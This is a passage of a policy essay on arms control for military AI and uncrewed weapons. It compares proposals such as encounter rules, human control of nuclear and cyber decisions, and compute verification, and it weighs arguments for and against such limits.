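Making a rival's weapon safer may also make it more effective, and neither side would want to help the other's missiles recognise their targets. Exchanges could avoid much of this problem by concentrating on behaviour that protects both sides, such as avoiding collisions and acting predictably after a lost signal.

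### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Is the limit clear? | Could a rival see a breach? | How soon? | Does each side gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter rules for uncrewed systems | Yes, if they specify distances and signals | Yes | Minutes | Yes, unless one side wants the encounters to be dangerous |
| Areas closed to armed uncrewed systems | The boundary is, "armed" less so | Sometimes | Hours or days, if at all | Only where neither side seems to give up a claim |
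| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | Mostly, with a gap for torpedoes | Rarely | Perhaps years | Probably for the United States and China, less clearly for Russia |
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes for the launch decision, no for advice | No | Perhaps never | Yes, but most give up little |
| Human approval of major cyberattacks | No | It may see the attack but not the approval | Often months | Yes, by avoiding an accidental crisis |
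| AI incident channel | Not yet | Only if a hidden incident comes out | Varies | Yes for visible accidents, less for secret ones |
| Exchanges on testing | Depends on what they cover | It can see who attends but not what they hold back | Immediately for attendance | Yes for safety functions, no for targeting |

Encounter rules do best, for much the same reasons INCSEA worked. The nuclear and cyber proposals address greater dangers but mostly rely on each government's own wish to stay in control.

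### Why software is so hard to check

If a drone asks its operator to approve each target, that step may be only a software setting. In that case, the owner could turn it off on a thousand drones overnight without changing how they look, and an inspection from the previous day would no longer show whether they require approval.

A drone's owner might drop a requirement for human approval without having planned to cheat. Armies expect heavy jamming in a major war, and a drone that needs approval to strike is useless when its link is broken. Shugart predicts that states would probably abandon any limits they had set on lethal autonomy once large-scale fighting began.

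The most developed ideas for checking AI without exposing secrets concern the training of large models. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain amount of computation. Large data centres are visible, and their operators could keep records that would show signs of tampering. Chips could also use cryptography to prove how much computation they had done without revealing the training method.

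Even such limited information could help a spy, who might combine it with satellite images and data on electricity use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Daley describes a vicious circle in which states share less because they fear spying, and their rivals, left in doubt, demand more information.

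How much doubt about compliance a government accepts is a political choice. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed that August avoided the problem by not banning underground tests.

Monitoring large training runs would also miss much military AI. Training software to recognise a truck takes far less computing power than training the most advanced models, and an army can change how it uses a model without training a new one.

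In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check after an attack whether a human had been in control. A state would record what the operator saw and ordered, and give an international body only a short code calculated from the record. The code would reveal nothing about the record's contents, but would no longer match if anyone changed them. If another state disputed the attack, the attacking state could produce the record and prove that it had not altered the contents since submitting the code.

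This would protect secrets in most cases, because a state would open only the disputed records. But a state could still stage a recording or leave some weapons out of the system, and a genuine record might show only that an officer pressed a button after two seconds.

### Would a rival cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a broad attack on limits of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute sceptical of arms control. They argue that Beijing favours such agreements because American law would enforce them in the United States while the Communist Party ignored them in China. They also think China would gain from slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They consider verification impossible because the same model can write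 a legal brief and plan a phishing campaign.

They instead want Washington to restrict China's access to chips, manufacturing tools, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West will keep control of these supplies for another five to ten years.

Their argument is strong against caps on models or computing power, where secret cheating could bring a lasting advantage, but much weaker against encounter rules. If Chinese boats ignored an agreed distance, American crews would know the same day and would have lost little by keeping to it themselves. Export controls can't replace such rules because they don't stop two drones from colliding.

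Dodge and Hochberg's better point is that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. A state that adopts a limit on military AI should therefore decide beforehand how it would respond to a violation. Shugart's measures include a right to suspend most of them, which allows a proportionate response without force. However, a suspension during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

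### Treaties, armed groups and speed

People who want a treaty have the opposite worry, that weak pledges will replace it. Governments could point to a vague declaration as proof that they had acted. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a broad code of conduct might slow momentum towards wider cooperation. Countries that disliked a draft might also start rival talks, as happened with rules for cyberspace.

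Kühn and Williams hope that informal steps will serve as a bridge until formal agreements become possible again, as happened in 1963, when the hotline agreement came less than two months before the test ban treaty. But Shugart expects lethal autonomous weapons to spread at sea and in the air whatever diplomats do, and recommends setting rules for living with them instead of trying to ban them. Campaigners could fairly object that such rules help make the weapons more acceptable. Yet because the United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty, waiting for one would leave their machines without any shared rules. The better course is to adopt narrow safety rules without presenting them as progress towards a ban.

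None of these arrangements would bind armed groups, many of which already have drones. Rules between states can still help a little. If state-owned craft normally broadcast their identity, a captain who meets a craft that does not has more reason to suspect an armed group and less to blame a rival navy. A state could exploit this by not identifying its own craft or by supplying a militia. The rules should also cover private contractors, since companies have operated uncrewed vessels for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

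Speed is a more serious problem. Machines may exchange fire or cyberattacks before any official can call the other side, so both sides would have to program the agreed behaviour in advance. For instance, a boat could turn away after losing its communications link, and defensive software could isolate an infected computer without striking back. Horowitz and Scharre warn that machines out of contact might keep fighting after their governments had agreed to a ceasefire. Missions that expire after a fixed time would reduce this risk.

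Sceptics also doubt that agreements can keep up with advances in AI. Perry World House replies that they only need to keep pace with military adoption of the technology, which takes years. This is convincing for nuclear command systems and large warships, but less so for small drones, which both armies in Ukraine have changed quickly.

### What one country could do alone

Shugart wants the United States to begin with a unilateral declaration, preferably alongside allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. The United States would declare that it will apply the existing encounter rules to its uncrewed craft, but reserve the right to suspend them. Horowitz and Scharre compare such a declaration to a driver announcing that he will keep to the right and suggesting that others do the same to avoid a crash.

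Acting alone makes sense when a state would want to keep the limit even if its rival ignored it. Encounter rules qualify because they protect a navy's own boats from collisions. Human control of nuclear weapons and major cyberattacks also qualifies. Closing an area to armed machines does not, since a state that withdrew alone might leave the area to its rival.

A declaration would have drawbacks. Shugart warns that China might be suspicious of rules the United States wrote first. Other ships could also exploit the boats' predictability. If American boats always turned away at one mile, Chinese ships could drive them out of an area by sailing towards them. The declaration should therefore require a boat to keep its distance only when it has lost contact, and otherwise to follow the normal rules about which vessel gives way.

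The United States also cannot protect its machines by itself. It can program a boat to broadcast its identity and avoid collisions, but only China can order its crews not to jam the boat or haul it aboard.
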